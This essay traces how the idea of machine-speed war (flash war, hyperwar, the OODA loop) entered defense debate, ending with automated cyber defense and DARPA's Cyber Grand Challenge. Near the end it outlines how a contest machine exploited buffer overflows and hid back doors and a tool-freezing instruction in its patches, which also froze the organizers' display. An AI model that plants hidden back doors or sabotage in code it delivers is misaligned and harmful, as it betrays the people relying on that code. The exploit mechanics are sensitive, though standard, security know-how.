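# Flash war, hyperwar and the battlefield singularity: how the idea of machine-speed war entered defense debate

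## What machine-speed war means and the ideas behind it

Machine-speed war is fighting in which automated decisions outpace human ones. Computers already find, track and rank some targets faster than any crew could, and a few kinds of weapon also fire without waiting for a person. Since the mid-2010s defense writers have asked what would happen if that pace spread from a few weapons to whole armed forces. Their three main terms for it, "flash war", "hyperwar" and "battlefield singularity", differ in meaning.

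A flash war is a conflict that starts or escalates through fast interactions between automated systems before people can stop it. The name copies "flash crash", a collapse in market prices within minutes that trading algorithms drive or worsen. Writers who use the term are warning of an accident. In the 1990s, "hyperwar" meant a very fast air campaign of simultaneous attacks, but since 2017 it has meant war in which humans are almost absent from the decision cycle. Writers on hyperwar describe a deliberate way of fighting and often urge their own side to prepare for it. The battlefield singularity, a term from Chinese military writing, is the predicted point at which human cognition can no longer keep up with the pace of combat.

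Evidence for one of these ideas is not necessarily evidence for the others. An armed force could choose to fight a hyperwar without ever getting into a flash war. Two forces with fairly modest automation could start a flash war by accident long before anyone reached a battlefield singularity.

### The OODA loop

Much of the case for speed rests on an idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described combat as a contest between two decision cycles. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. Defense writers call this cycle the OODA loop, after the initials of its four steps.

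A made-up example shows why relative speed looks decisive. Suppose one side needs 30 minutes to go round the loop and the other needs 10. By the time the slower side acts on what it saw at the start, the faster side has changed the situation twice and is about to change it again, so the slower side's orders no longer fit. The slower side then finds the new situation more confusing, takes longer to make sense of it, and falls further behind. This is what it means for the faster side to get "inside" its opponent's loop.

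A ten-minute decision loop beats a 30-minute one but loses to a 5-minute one. If both sides halve their times, neither gains on the other, but each has half as long to think. If they keep halving them, a person eventually becomes the slowest part of the loop. US Navy captain Sadler (2016) drew that conclusion openly in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*. In a list of advantages, he wrote that staying inside an adversary's loop takes machines that engage targets at increasing speed, which "diminishes direct human control".

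Critics have long thought the loop too simple and too focused on speed. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) collects their complaints, including that the idea has little to offer outside air combat, for instance in nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies. Boyd's defenders reply that the critics are attacking the popular four-step version. In Boyd's own fuller version, orientation is the most important step. It draws on culture, experience and new information, and it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". On that reading, a force can go through the loop very quickly and still lose because it misunderstands the situation. The article adds that machine learning gets worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war, or where an enemy has tampered with them. This is a good objection to automating a general's decisions,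 but it applies much less to a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, which needs hardly any orientation.

### In, on and out of the loop

Missile defense is also the easiest place to see what people mean by a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Rapier, a British air-defense system, takes 6 seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A hypothetical battery with about that much time and a crew in charge can illustrate all three terms.

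With a human in the loop, the computer detects the incoming missile, works out its path, proposes a shot and waits for an operator to approve it. If ten missiles arrive together, the operator has to approve ten shots. With a human on the loop, the crew switches the battery to automatic and watches as it fires at whatever meets its criteria, unless somebody halts it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time, perhaps because nobody is watching or the communications link is down. Moving from "in" to "on" need not involve new hardware. SIPRI describes both as modes of the same fire-control systems, and for a system such as the Patriot the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances.

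The criteria are crude. The Phalanx, a gun that protects ships at close range, checks whether an object is getting nearer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship being defended, and whether its speed falls within preset limits. It does not identify who launched the object or why.

In practice, the line between "on" and "out of" the loop is blurry. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gave the example of an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car who is free to grab the wheel in dense highway traffic. He called this "merely the illusion of control", and the supervisor of a very fast weapon can be in the same position. A crew on the loop may be too late to prevent the first bad shot, but it can stop later ones.

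Short warning times do not always remove people from the decision to fire. The US C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. It automates nearly the whole sequence, including a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, but an operator still confirms each target. A person's approval does not guarantee a good decision, either. On July 3, 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending on them.

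By 2016 supervised systems were common. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can run with a human on the loop, and Scharre repeated the figure the next year. The count is slightly generous because their list includes countries that "employ or have in development" such a system. SIPRI counted 89 countries with automatic air defenses, a broader class that dates back to the Second World War.

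So machine-speed fighting was already decades old, but only in one limited form. Scharre and Horowitz point out that these systems guard bases and vehicles with people in them, fire at missiles, rockets and aircraft but never at people, and have crews close enough to shut them down by hand. The debate is about what happens once those limits no longer apply.

### Stability and escalation

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. The idea comes from nuclear deterrence. If each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack and hit back, neither gains by going first, and both can wait. But if leaders believe that whoever moves first with fast machines will win, stopping to check a report or telephone the other capital starts to look dangerous. Their rivals can reason the same way, and know that these leaders do. American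 officials have also used the term more broadly. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, used the phrase "comprehensive strategic stability" in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017) to mean a world that avoids both major war between large powers and a breakdown of the global system. Faster American forces could serve stability in Work's sense by deterring an attack, and damage it in the narrower sense by making a crisis more tense. This is partly why people who disagree about speed can all say they favor stability.

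Inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows in scale or violence although no leader intended it, can happen without a malfunction. Scharre imagined a government sending an autonomous radar-hunting drone to patrol a disputed area during a period of tension. The drone finds and destroys an enemy radar, which would be a legitimate target in wartime. It has done what its programmers wanted, but nobody had decided to open fire that day. Scharre argued that putting such a drone on patrol could amount to handing over the decision to begin hostilities. What happens next depends on the other government, which cannot easily tell whether anyone ordered the attack.

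### The setting from 2014 to 2016

In 2014 the US Defense Department announced its Third Offset Strategy. An "offset" here is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's strength elsewhere. In Sadler's account, tactical nuclear weapons offset the Soviet Union's larger forces in the 1950s, and precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft did so from the 1970s. By the 2010s China and Russia had their own precision weapons. The third offset was supposed to come from technologies including robotics and autonomy, which MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy* lists among the program's first target areas.

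Work was the strategy's main public advocate, and he presented it as a matter of machines helping people. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reported that on May 2, 2016, at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, he described the strategy's core as the hypothesis that advances in AI and autonomy would open a new era of "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". By Sadler's figures, the Pentagon sought $18 billion over five years, including $3 billion for teaming people with machines. The first year's $3.6 billion was less than 1 percent of the defense budget.

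In May 2014, governments held their first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 54 non-governmental organizations, was already pressing for a ban. Few states had a policy on such weapons, though the Pentagon had issued a directive in 2012. The talks dealt mainly with civilians and the laws of war. At the second round, in April 2015, Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urged delegates to also consider the conditions that could start a war. His talk, which CNAS published as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), gave three reasons why armed forces might want autonomous weapons: speed, the need to keep unmanned vehicles fighting when communications fail, and the fear that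 others would build such weapons first.

In May 2016 Work combined speed with that fear in a question that later writers have often quoted. He asked his audience to suppose that America's competitors went over to "Terminators" while American machines were still only helping humans. If the Terminators then turned out to "make decisions faster, even if they're bad," he asked, "how would we respond?" A slide by Scharre in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* preserves the wording. With "even if they're bad", Work was allowing that a poor decision made early might beat a good one made late. That follows from the simple OODA loop and is believable in a dogfight, but it was a conjecture about war in general.

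His colleagues disagreed about the answer. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned in August 2016 that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage if it insisted on human control and its adversaries did not, Breaking Defense reported. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in July 2017 that he wanted to keep people involved in decisions to take lethal action. Both were arguing about what rivals might do. In February 2016, Scharre had noted that no country had said it planned to build fully autonomous weapons, though few had renounced them.

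### Three kinds of speed

Work's question does not specify which decisions the Terminators would make faster, and much of the later writing is just as vague. At least three things can speed up in a war.

Machine speed can refer to the speed of a single engagement, measured from detecting a particular target to firing at it. In missile defense, the incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond, and machines plainly outperform people. But the advantage depends on the target being fast. Scharre observed that the time an operator needs to authorize a shot matters little against soldiers attacking on foot, because they can only run so fast. He also thought that in many other applications a person could keep approving targets without much delay.

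The targeting cycle of a campaign is slower and can take hours or days. In each cycle, a force finds targets, chooses among them, assigns weapons, strikes, checks the results and starts again. Work was mostly promising to speed up this cycle. *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016) reports that in September 2016 he described battle networks that would help commanders decide faster than ever before. The cycle can speed up without any weapon firing by itself. A decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person, can multiply the number of strikes while a human approves every one. The worry in that case is that each approval may get too little thought.

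Political escalation is the pace at which governments go from an incident to a war, or from a small war to a larger one. Leaders set this pace, often over days or weeks, and can slow it if they want to.

Arguments about machine-speed war often begin with one of these speeds and end with another. Sadler moves from machines that engage targets quickly to an advantage over an adversary's entire decision cycle, and Scharre moves from an accelerating pace of battle to conflicts that "quickly spiral out of human control". Either could be right, but each needs to explain how speed at one level leads to speed at the next. Automated weapons might inflict losses so heavy that a government feels it must respond at once, or they might be authorized to attack targets the other side cannot bear to lose. Without such a link, governments could still be negotiating the morning after their forces exchanged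 a thousand automated shots in a minute.

Leaders can also run out of time when no autonomous weapon is involved. In 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and on Russian radar it resembled an American submarine-launched nuclear missile. As Scharre recounts, officers brought the nuclear briefcase to President Boris Yeltsin, who was discussing a response with his commanders when they learned that the rocket was harmless.

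## "Hyperwar" in the air-power debate after the 1991 Gulf War

"Hyperwar" originally meant very fast bombing that people planned in advance. Colonel John Warden, a US Air Force officer who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, used the word in his chapter of Shultz and Pfaltzgraff's *The Future of Air Power in the Aftermath of the Gulf War* (1992), a book that grew out of an April 1991 conference. This was 25 years before the essay that often gets credit for coining it, written in 2017 by John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur. Warden called the Gulf War the first hyperwar and listed four features that made it one, none of which was decision-making by computers: high technology, unusually accurate weapons, surprise through stealth, and the ability to attack all of an enemy's most important sites almost at once.

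Warden may not have invented the word "hyperwar". *Hyperwar*, an unsigned and unfinished study that cites nothing later than February 1992, credits it to "Combat Enters Hyperwar Era", a *Defense News* article by Thomas Kearney and Rosanne Bailey. Warden does cite Dan Simmons's science-fiction novel *Hyperion* in "Air Theory for the Twenty-First Century", his chapter of Schneider and Grinter's *Battlefield of the Future* (1998), the revised edition of a 1995 book. He credits Simmons (whom he calls "Don") with the term "datasphere", which he uses for the information an enemy depends on, and not with "hyperwar".

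### Five rings and parallel attack

Warden thought the purpose of war was to make an enemy's leaders concede something. Destroying their army was one way to do that, but in his view usually a costly one. In Shultz and Pfaltzgraff's volume, he described a state as five concentric rings. The leadership is at the center because only leaders can make concessions. The next ring is the essential industries, above all electricity and oil refining, followed by the transport network, then the population and its food supply. The armed forces form the outermost ring and shield the others.

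A commander should strike as near the center as he can reach, partly because there are fewer targets there. In Warden's example, the enemy has 30,000 tanks. Attackers may not need to find them all if they can destroy the few hundred points that supply fuel or ammunition. They may not need to hit those points if they can halt the whole society by wrecking dozens of power systems, and they can leave the power systems alone if they can capture, kill or isolate the leader.

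By 1995 Warden was applying the rings to almost any organization, including drug cartels and electric companies. He often aimed for paralysis, in which the enemy's forces survive but can no longer do their job. His example was General George Patton's Third Army, which raced across France in 1944. The Germans could have stopped Patton's advance by cutting off his information, so he no longer knew where to send troops and supplies. Failing that, they could have cut off his fuel. Either way, the army would still have had its tanks but would have moved slowly.

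Speed matters in this theory mainly because the defender can make repairs. Suppose a country has 150 vital sites and can repair five a day. It can keep up with an attacker who hits five a day, but one who hits all 150 on the first night leaves it with a month of repairs and crews without power or telephones. Warden called the first approach serial attack and the second parallel attack, which he compared to death by a thousand cuts. He estimated that a state has only a few hundred vital targets, each with about ten aim points.

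The terms "serial" and "parallel" come from electrical circuits, as the Air & Space Forces Association's *Firing for Effects* explains. In a series circuit, current has to pass through one bulb to reach the next, much as earlier air forces had to fight through radars, airfields and missile sites to reach more valuable targets. In a parallel circuit, every bulb lights when the switch closes. Colonel Richard Szafranski, another Air Force officer, wrote in his chapter of Schneider and Grinter's book that hyperwar results when parallel attacks come simultaneously or at great speed.

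### The opening of the air campaign

The main example was the night of January 17, 1991. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, coalition aircraft struck more than 50 targets in the first 90 minutes and flew some 1,300 offensive sorties (each one flight by one aircraft) against 152 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's July 1991 interim report to Congress, which the *Hyperwar* study draws on, instead lists more than 1,300 combat sorties, of which over 800 were strikes by fixed-wing aircraft, plus 106 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Warden calculated that the coalition hit three times as many targets in Iraq that day as the US Eighth Air Force hit in Germany in all of 1943.

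Stealth, precision and a change in planning made this possible. Planners first meant to destroy Iraq's air-defense control centers completely, which would have limited the F-117 stealth bombers to two targets on the first day. They then settled for damaging each center enough to stop it from working when it mattered. That freed aircraft for other sites, and the F-117s attacked 76 targets.

People made these decisions slowly. The campaign's planners began work in late August 1990, more than four months before the first bomb fell. Someone in the air or on the ground still had to mark each target for a guided bomb, usually with a laser. The coalition had sped up the delivery of a plan, so the first hyperwar was an example of a fast campaign and provides little evidence about machine speed.

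The political result came more slowly. Iraq's telephone system failed within minutes and Baghdad lost its lights soon after, yet the war lasted six weeks. Warden thought Saddam Hussein might have sued for peace on the first morning if he had understood what was happening. He said Saddam did not understand partly because the attacks had wrecked the system that would have carried the damage reports. The planners had foreseen this and intended to send Saddam accurate reports themselves, but they never managed to. This is awkward for Warden's theory, because he wanted enemy leaders to weigh their losses and give in, but his method began by cutting off their news of those losses.

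### Szafranski's objections

Szafranski accepted that air power had been very effective against Iraq but doubted that Warden had found a general theory of war. One of his objections was that the attacks had not been simultaneous, since the coalition had to deal with Iraq's air defenses first, as any air force must. He called the result a compressed serial attack. This objection seems fairly weak, and he partly conceded this by allowing that compression can have the same effect as simultaneity. In the repair example above, it makes no difference to the defender whether 150 sites fail in one minute or in one night.

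Szafranski's objection about the choice of enemy is much stronger. An industrial state has large, fixed targets such as power stations, ministries and rail bridges. Terrorists and insurgents also have leaders and supplies, so the five rings apply to them in principle, but an air planner cannot find those leaders and supplies to bomb them. Szafranski pointed to Somalia, Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia as recent cases in which air power had achieved little. He expected technology to make even states harder to target. Bombers can easily hit a mainframe computer, but not a network of laptops, and leaders with good communications need not be in a headquarters or even in their own country.

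The Gulf War supports him here. Iraq moved its Scud missiles on mobile launchers and fired them with little or no warning. Coalition aircraft never stopped the launches, although Warden credited them with cutting the rate by about 80 percent from the first few days. Aircrews did this by rushing to places where a missile had just been fired, trying to arrive before the launcher drove away.

Szafranski went on to list ways for a country to defeat a hyperwar:

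- It could scatter its military equipment and mix it with civilian facilities, so that an attacker would have to strike hospitals and hotels.
- It could put nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on mobile launchers.
- It could bury whatever it cannot move.
- Once under attack, it could change in ways the attacker does not expect, for instance by switching off its own electricity so that nobody can tell which power stations still work.
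- It could attack the other side's information, both with propaganda aimed at the public and with computer viruses.

He also noticed that the planning could not keep up with the bombing. The coalition assigned its aircraft through a long daily document called the air tasking order, which took so long to produce that, in his view, the enemy had already changed by the time the aircraft flew. The *Hyperwar* study describes what may be an example. Aircraft bombed the al-Hartha power plant in Basra 13 times, although the first attack had shut it down completely, and the last raid came half an hour before the ceasefire. The plant was reportedly hit again because it was on the list of backup targets for pilots who could not reach their main ones. People could still catch such waste. In mid-February an intelligence report judged that the campaign against Iraq's electricity had fallen short because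 some sites had not suffered the required damage, but the planning cell knew that Baghdad's power was already off and cut back the strikes.

Szafranski also suspected that the new theories were partly about how resources would be divided among the services. Budgets were shrinking, and a doctrine in which aircraft win wars was convenient for the Air Force. The Project on Defense Alternatives noted in 1994, however, that General Charles Horner, who had commanded the coalition's air forces, said he did not know what people meant by an "air power revolution".

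### The premium on striking first

Szafranski observed that hyperwar closely resembled the SIOP, the American plan for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The SIOP sorted its targets into leadership, nuclear forces, the economy and other military forces. Its planners also wanted to hit everything at once, shock the whole system and prevent recovery. In theory, they could time launches from land and sea so that all the warheads would appear on Soviet radar together. Szafranski thought the switch to conventional weapons was important but did not make a new theory. He reported that a historian working on the official Gulf War air power survey had made the same comparison and was told that the Air Force had come up with parallel war by itself, whereas the SIOP belonged to more than one service.

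If hyperwar plans resemble nuclear plans, they should share the best-known danger of nuclear plans, the incentive to strike first. Warden saw this in 1991 and presented it as a finding. Because hyperwar is so hard to defend against or absorb, he wrote in Shultz and Pfaltzgraff's volume, "the premium for striking first is higher than ever". The anonymous *Hyperwar* study presented the same point as a warning, in a section headed "Temptation to Preemption". It predicted that leaders who knew what it was like to be on the receiving end would feel great pressure to attack early and would put less effort into diplomacy. Conventional weapons might make this worse, because they lack the taboo that surrounds nuclear and chemical ones. In the Gulf War, the coalition had spent five and a half months moving forces into place, which gave diplomats time to work. The study expected long-range stealth bombers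 to remove that delay.

The argument is plausible, but the Gulf War did not test it. Iraq had months of warning and still lost its air defenses on the first night, so surprise may have mattered less than the gap in technology. The danger was also one-sided, since only the United States could strike this way in the 1990s, and Warden guessed that other countries might need two decades to catch up. Weaker states faced different pressures. In his 1995 chapter, Warden expected them to try to get what they wanted before the United States chose to intervene. In the same book, Barry Schneider warned that a state with vulnerable nuclear, chemical or biological weapons might use them early for fear of losing them.

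### From fast campaigns to machine decisions

By the mid-1990s these writers had described two places where people slowed a campaign down, the headquarters that wrote the air tasking order and the aircraft, where the crew marked a target for each bomb. *Hyperwar* predicted that the second delay would disappear because future bombers would drop guided weapons in large numbers, and some of the weapons would find and destroy moving armored vehicles by themselves.

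*Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams 2001) turned such expectations into a general argument about the human role in war. Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who had specialized in military intelligence, published the article in *Parameters*, the Army War College's journal. According to a news item that I. M. Esperto copied to a pilots' forum, Adams argued that new weapons and military systems would be so fast, small and numerous that together they would make the battlefield too complex for humans to direct. Armed forces would therefore need weapons with much more autonomy. Adams insisted that this was "not a consideration for the remote science-fiction future", because systems already in development would work "increasingly without meaningful human intervention". He singled out the networks that link sensors, computers and commanders.

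An army can handle more targets by adding operators, but that doesn't help when a decision has to happen in two seconds. If an operator needs 30 seconds to judge a target, one operator can judge 120 an hour, and a network that finds 1,200 an hour needs ten operators. When decisions are complex, adding operators helps less because their choices affect one another and they lose time coordinating. So Adams's conclusion is strongest for very fast engagements, where missile defenses had already borne it out, and weaker for slower work such as choosing a day's bombing targets. His forecast of weapons that fight without people was early. Fifteen years later, most systems that could fire on their own still only guarded ships, bases and vehicles. But his subject stayed current, and *Parameters* carried the article again in 2011.

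Adams's subject is much closer to today's meaning of "hyperwar" than Warden's was. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, from the US Marine Corps University, applies the word to a future in which the OODA loop may include almost no human decisions. Warden's hyperwar also took leaders out of the loop, but they were the enemy's leaders, cut off by the bombing of telephone exchanges. In the newer version, a force also hands its own decisions to machines because its people have become too slow.

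In the newer idea, as in the older one, the aim is to act so quickly that the enemy cannot respond, which gives an advantage to the side that goes first. But Warden was writing about a war in which one side was fast and the other was helpless. If both sides have fast machines, each has a reason to fear the other's first move, the same problem nuclear planners had faced with the SIOP.

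## Automated cyber defense from 2010 to 2016

Adams had expected human control to weaken in the networks that link sensors, computers and commanders. Computer networks were also the first area in which senior US officials openly argued that machines had to make decisions because people were too slow. Malicious code can cross a network in milliseconds, while an analyst needs minutes to read an alert and may need hours to work out what it means. If someone has to approve each response, the approval will often come too late.

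### "Network speed"

William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, put this case to a wide audience in *Defending a New Domain*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. "Milliseconds can make a difference," Lynn (2010) wrote, so the armed forces had to respond to attacks as they happened or even before they arrived. Ordinary upkeep, such as updating firewalls, would handle part of the problem, as would sensors that detect intrusions. For the rest, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, had pioneered what Lynn called active defenses, which he described as "part sensor, part sentry, part sharpshooter". These scanned traffic where military networks meet the open internet and used intelligence warnings to stop malicious code automatically. They already protected the whole ".mil" domain.

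In *Remarks on NATO Cyber Security*, a speech he gave in Brussels in September 2010, Lynn said that defenses had to respond "at network speed". He said that a keystroke travels twice around the world in 300 milliseconds, but that identifying an attacker may take months. The 300-millisecond figure is slightly low, since a signal in optical fiber needs about 400 milliseconds to go that far. A machine can block a piece of code without knowing who sent it, whereas retaliation requires knowing the sender. Lynn's argument for speed therefore supports automatic blocking but not automatic retaliation.

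Other officials made similar points. General Keith Alexander, who led the NSA and the new US Cyber Command, told a congressional committee that a cyberattack "is over before you know what happened", according to Brookings' *Voices from the Cyber Past* (2016). A year later he told the same committee that cyberspace changes every time someone switches on a networked device. In March 2012 Michael Donley, the secretary of the Air Force, said that Boyd's OODA loop "operates at network speed" in cyberspace.

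The breach that Lynn described at the start of both his article and his speech began in 2008, when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Code from a foreign intelligence agency then spread through classified and unclassified systems without anyone noticing. A faster response would not have helped until something had detected the code.

The number of intrusion attempts was a better reason to automate. The Pentagon's *Department of Defense Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace* (July 2011) reported millions of probes of its networks every day. At one million a day, spending one minute on each would take about 2,100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The count is imprecise, since a year earlier Lynn had written of thousands of probes and millions of scans, and most such contacts do no harm. Still, no staff could look at them all. The strategy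 also concluded that good "cyber hygiene", such as keeping software up to date, could deal with most malicious acts against the Pentagon's systems. People can do that work before an attack arrives, so speed was only part of the answer.

The 2011 strategy also officially defined active cyber defense as a "synchronized, real-time capability to discover, detect, analyze, and mitigate threats and vulnerabilities". The definition covers stopping malicious activity before it affects military networks and finding intruders who get through, but it does not mention striking back. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and the Pentagon's Cyber Strategy* noted at the time that Lynn's "sharpshooter" had suggested something more aggressive. According to *Lynn: Cyber Strategy's Thrust Is Defensive*, he later said active defense meant being able to "hunt on your own networks". He added that Cyber Command had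 "a full spectrum of capabilities", so the Pentagon had left offensive action out of the definition but had not given it up.

Lynn had identified the main difficulty in 2010. If defenses must act in milliseconds, people must write the rules of engagement largely in advance. Those rules must distinguish between hobbyists, criminals, spies and states beginning an attack, and set a lawful and proportionate response to each. Lynn called this "exceedingly difficult". The test for a Phalanx gun is much easier, because the gun can measure whether an object is coming toward the ship, while nothing in a stream of data reliably shows who sent it or why.

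### MonsterMind

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked the agency's documents a year earlier, told the writer James Bamford in an interview for *Wired* that the agency was building a system that would retaliate by itself. According to the summary of the interview in The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, software code-named MonsterMind would watch internet traffic for patterns that indicated a known or suspected foreign attack. It would block the attack and could then strike back without human involvement.

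Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also thought the program threatened privacy, because the NSA would need access to virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad.

Lynn himself had warned in his 2010 article that attacks often come from hijacked servers in neutral countries and that responding to them could have unintended consequences. Automatic retaliation increases this risk because an attacker who knows the rule can choose the target of the retaliation. Zager and Zager (2017), in *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, drew a similar lesson from Operation Bolo in the Vietnam War, when American fighters flew the routes and used the call signs of bombers. North Vietnamese controllers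 reacted as they always did and sent their aircraft into an ambush. The Americans won because they could predict the reaction, and a machine that follows fixed rules can be very predictable.

On the day of the *Wired* story, the international relations blog Duck of Minerva published a legal critique, *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014). The post argued that the laws of war limit attacks to military objectives, and that American practice requires a commander to choose each target and a military lawyer to review it. An automatic counterstrike would bypass both the commander and the lawyer. The programmer would also have to decide how much force is proportionate before knowing what the attack was.

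The claim that an automated response breaks the law "by definition" is too strong. Commanders already approve criteria for air-defense guns in advance, and they could in principle approve a list of permitted responses to cyberattacks. The post's more convincing argument is that there is no hurry to hit back once the system has blocked an attack. The most likely exception is an attack that floods a network's connection with traffic. Blocking the traffic at the network's boundary may not restore the connection, so the defender has some reason to disable the sources quickly. However, the sources are often hijacked computers whose owners know nothing about the attack.

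Nobody outside the NSA has confirmed that MonsterMind could do what Snowden described. Bamford's report relied on interviews with Snowden and called the program "in the works". The NSA declined to comment on specifics, and its spokeswoman said that Snowden should talk to the Justice Department. It never became clear whether the agency finished the program, whether the software could attack as well as block, or what "firing back" would have done to the targeted computer. The Duck of Minerva post stated that the NSA was already using MonsterMind, which went beyond the evidence.

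### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Two years later the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a public test of network defense by machines alone. On August 4, 2016, seven machines competed in Las Vegas in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA (2016) called the first all-machine hacking tournament. The agency hoped to speed up the repair of software flaws, which analysts had estimated lasted ten months on average before anyone found and fixed them.

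The contest was a version of capture the flag, a game that human hackers play. Each team receives the same set of flawed programs and must keep its copies running. It looks for flaws, repairs them in its own copies and uses them to break into its opponents' copies. A team proves a break-in by retrieving a secret piece of data, the "flag". More than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final, where an air gap cut their machines off from everyone, including their builders.

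Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, explain how the machine they built at the University of California, Santa Barbara worked. It began with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. When fuzzing got stuck because the program required one exact value, such as a password, the machine switched to symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown in a set of equations and solves for a value that passes the check. Symbolic execution is slow, so the machine used it only at these points.

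Once an input crashed a program, the machine tried to turn the crash into a break-in. Suppose a program sets aside 20 bytes of memory for a user's name but does not check the name's length. A longer name overwrites the next four bytes, which hold the address of the instruction the program will run next. The machine finds that bytes 21 to 24 of the name control this address. It then builds a name with its own code in the first 20 bytes and the address of that code in the next four, which makes the program run the code.

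Mechanical Phish could patch a program without first identifying its flaws. It added general protections, such as encrypting return addresses, and made the program more efficient to offset the extra computing resources they used. It also hid a back door in its patches in case a rival copied them, and an instruction that could freeze a common analysis tool. The instruction was meant for rivals, but during the final it froze the organizers' display system, without doing harm, when they tried to show an attack on one of the patched programs.

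Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. The machines found and repaired some flaws within seconds. Tom Geller counted 421 new pieces of security software in his report for Communications of the ACM. Researchers had studied a notorious flaw in the email program Sendmail because automated tools could not find it, and one machine demonstrated a version of that flaw.

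The scoring data make the result look less impressive. In each round, a program's score was 100 multiplied by three numbers: availability, from 0 to 1; security, from 1 to 2; and success in attacking others, also from 1 to 2. The maximum was therefore 400 points, but a machine that did nothing still earned 200, or 100 if somebody had found a way to break in. A machine that put a patch into service lost a round's worth of defense points. A security researcher who writes as fuzyll (2016) calculated from the published data, in *the only winning move*, that an idle machine would have come third. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues ran a similar calculation and also worked out how their own machine would have scored if it had patched less.

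| Machine or strategy | Points |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish, patching only after finding a way to break in (simulated) | 271,506 |
| Mayhem (first place) | 270,042 |
| Mechanical Phish, never patching (simulated) | 267,065 |
| Xandra (second place) | 262,036 |
| Idle machine, estimate by fuzyll | 258,500 |
| Idle machine, estimate by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues | 255,678 |
| Mechanical Phish (third place) | 254,452 |
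| Crspy (last place) | 236,248 |

Mayhem broke down partway through and stopped finding new attacks. In fuzyll's table, it did not outscore the idle machine in any of the last 58 of the 96 rounds, and it won on the lead it had already built. Mechanical Phish broke into 15 of the 82 programs, more than any rival, but lost because it installed patches as soon as it could make them. UC Santa Barbara reported that Mechanical Phish's builders had expected opponents to attack everything, as human players do, but the other machines attacked only a fraction of the flaws. The simulations assume that these machines would have behaved the same way against a different strategy, and fuzyll warned that an idle machine might have suffered some attacks that the data do not record. Even so, the contest is a good counterexample to the simple OODA loop, because Mechanical Phish acted quickly and often and would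 have done better by waiting.

### Mayhem against human teams

The next day Mayhem entered the annual capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacking conference, against 14 human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the DARPA program, said that any finish except last place "would be shocking". Mayhem finished last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, but it was less than 2 percent behind the team above it. LegitBS (2016), which organized the tournament, also reported that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

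The comparison was not quite fair to either side. The humans had to play under rules the organizers had copied from the machines' contest. Both events used DECREE, an operating system that made programs much easier for a machine to analyze because it had seven basic functions, compared with more than 300 in Linux. On the other hand, the tournament had at most about a dozen programs, all very hard, according to ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, and the organizers had built a new technical setup for it.

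Mechanical Phish also took part, helping its builders' human team. When team members looked for flaws in a program, it used their inputs as starting points for its own search. This led it to flaws deep in the programs that it could not have reached alone, and more than half the flaws the combined team found came from the machine building on human input. This was close to the human-machine teaming that Robert Work was then promoting, though the team finished tenth.

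### From networks to weapons

In his prologue to *The Fifth Domain* (2017), an issue of the US military journal *PRISM*, General Selva wrote that "we cannot win cyber defense by having humans react to intrusions at human speed". He wanted machines to monitor and defend the networks while giving people options to decide on. He evidently did not think the need for speed was a strong enough reason to automate killing, because in July 2017 he wanted to keep people in decisions to take lethal action.

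Writers on autonomous weapons nevertheless took two ideas from cyber defense. The first was that a defender must use machines if the attacker does, despite any concerns about the risks. The second was that when two sides' automatic responses trigger each other, neither side's programmer can foresee the whole sequence. The Duck of Minerva post had noted that a counterstrike might set off another response, "either automatically or not", and Scharre would soon imagine two countries hacking back at each other in a spiral.

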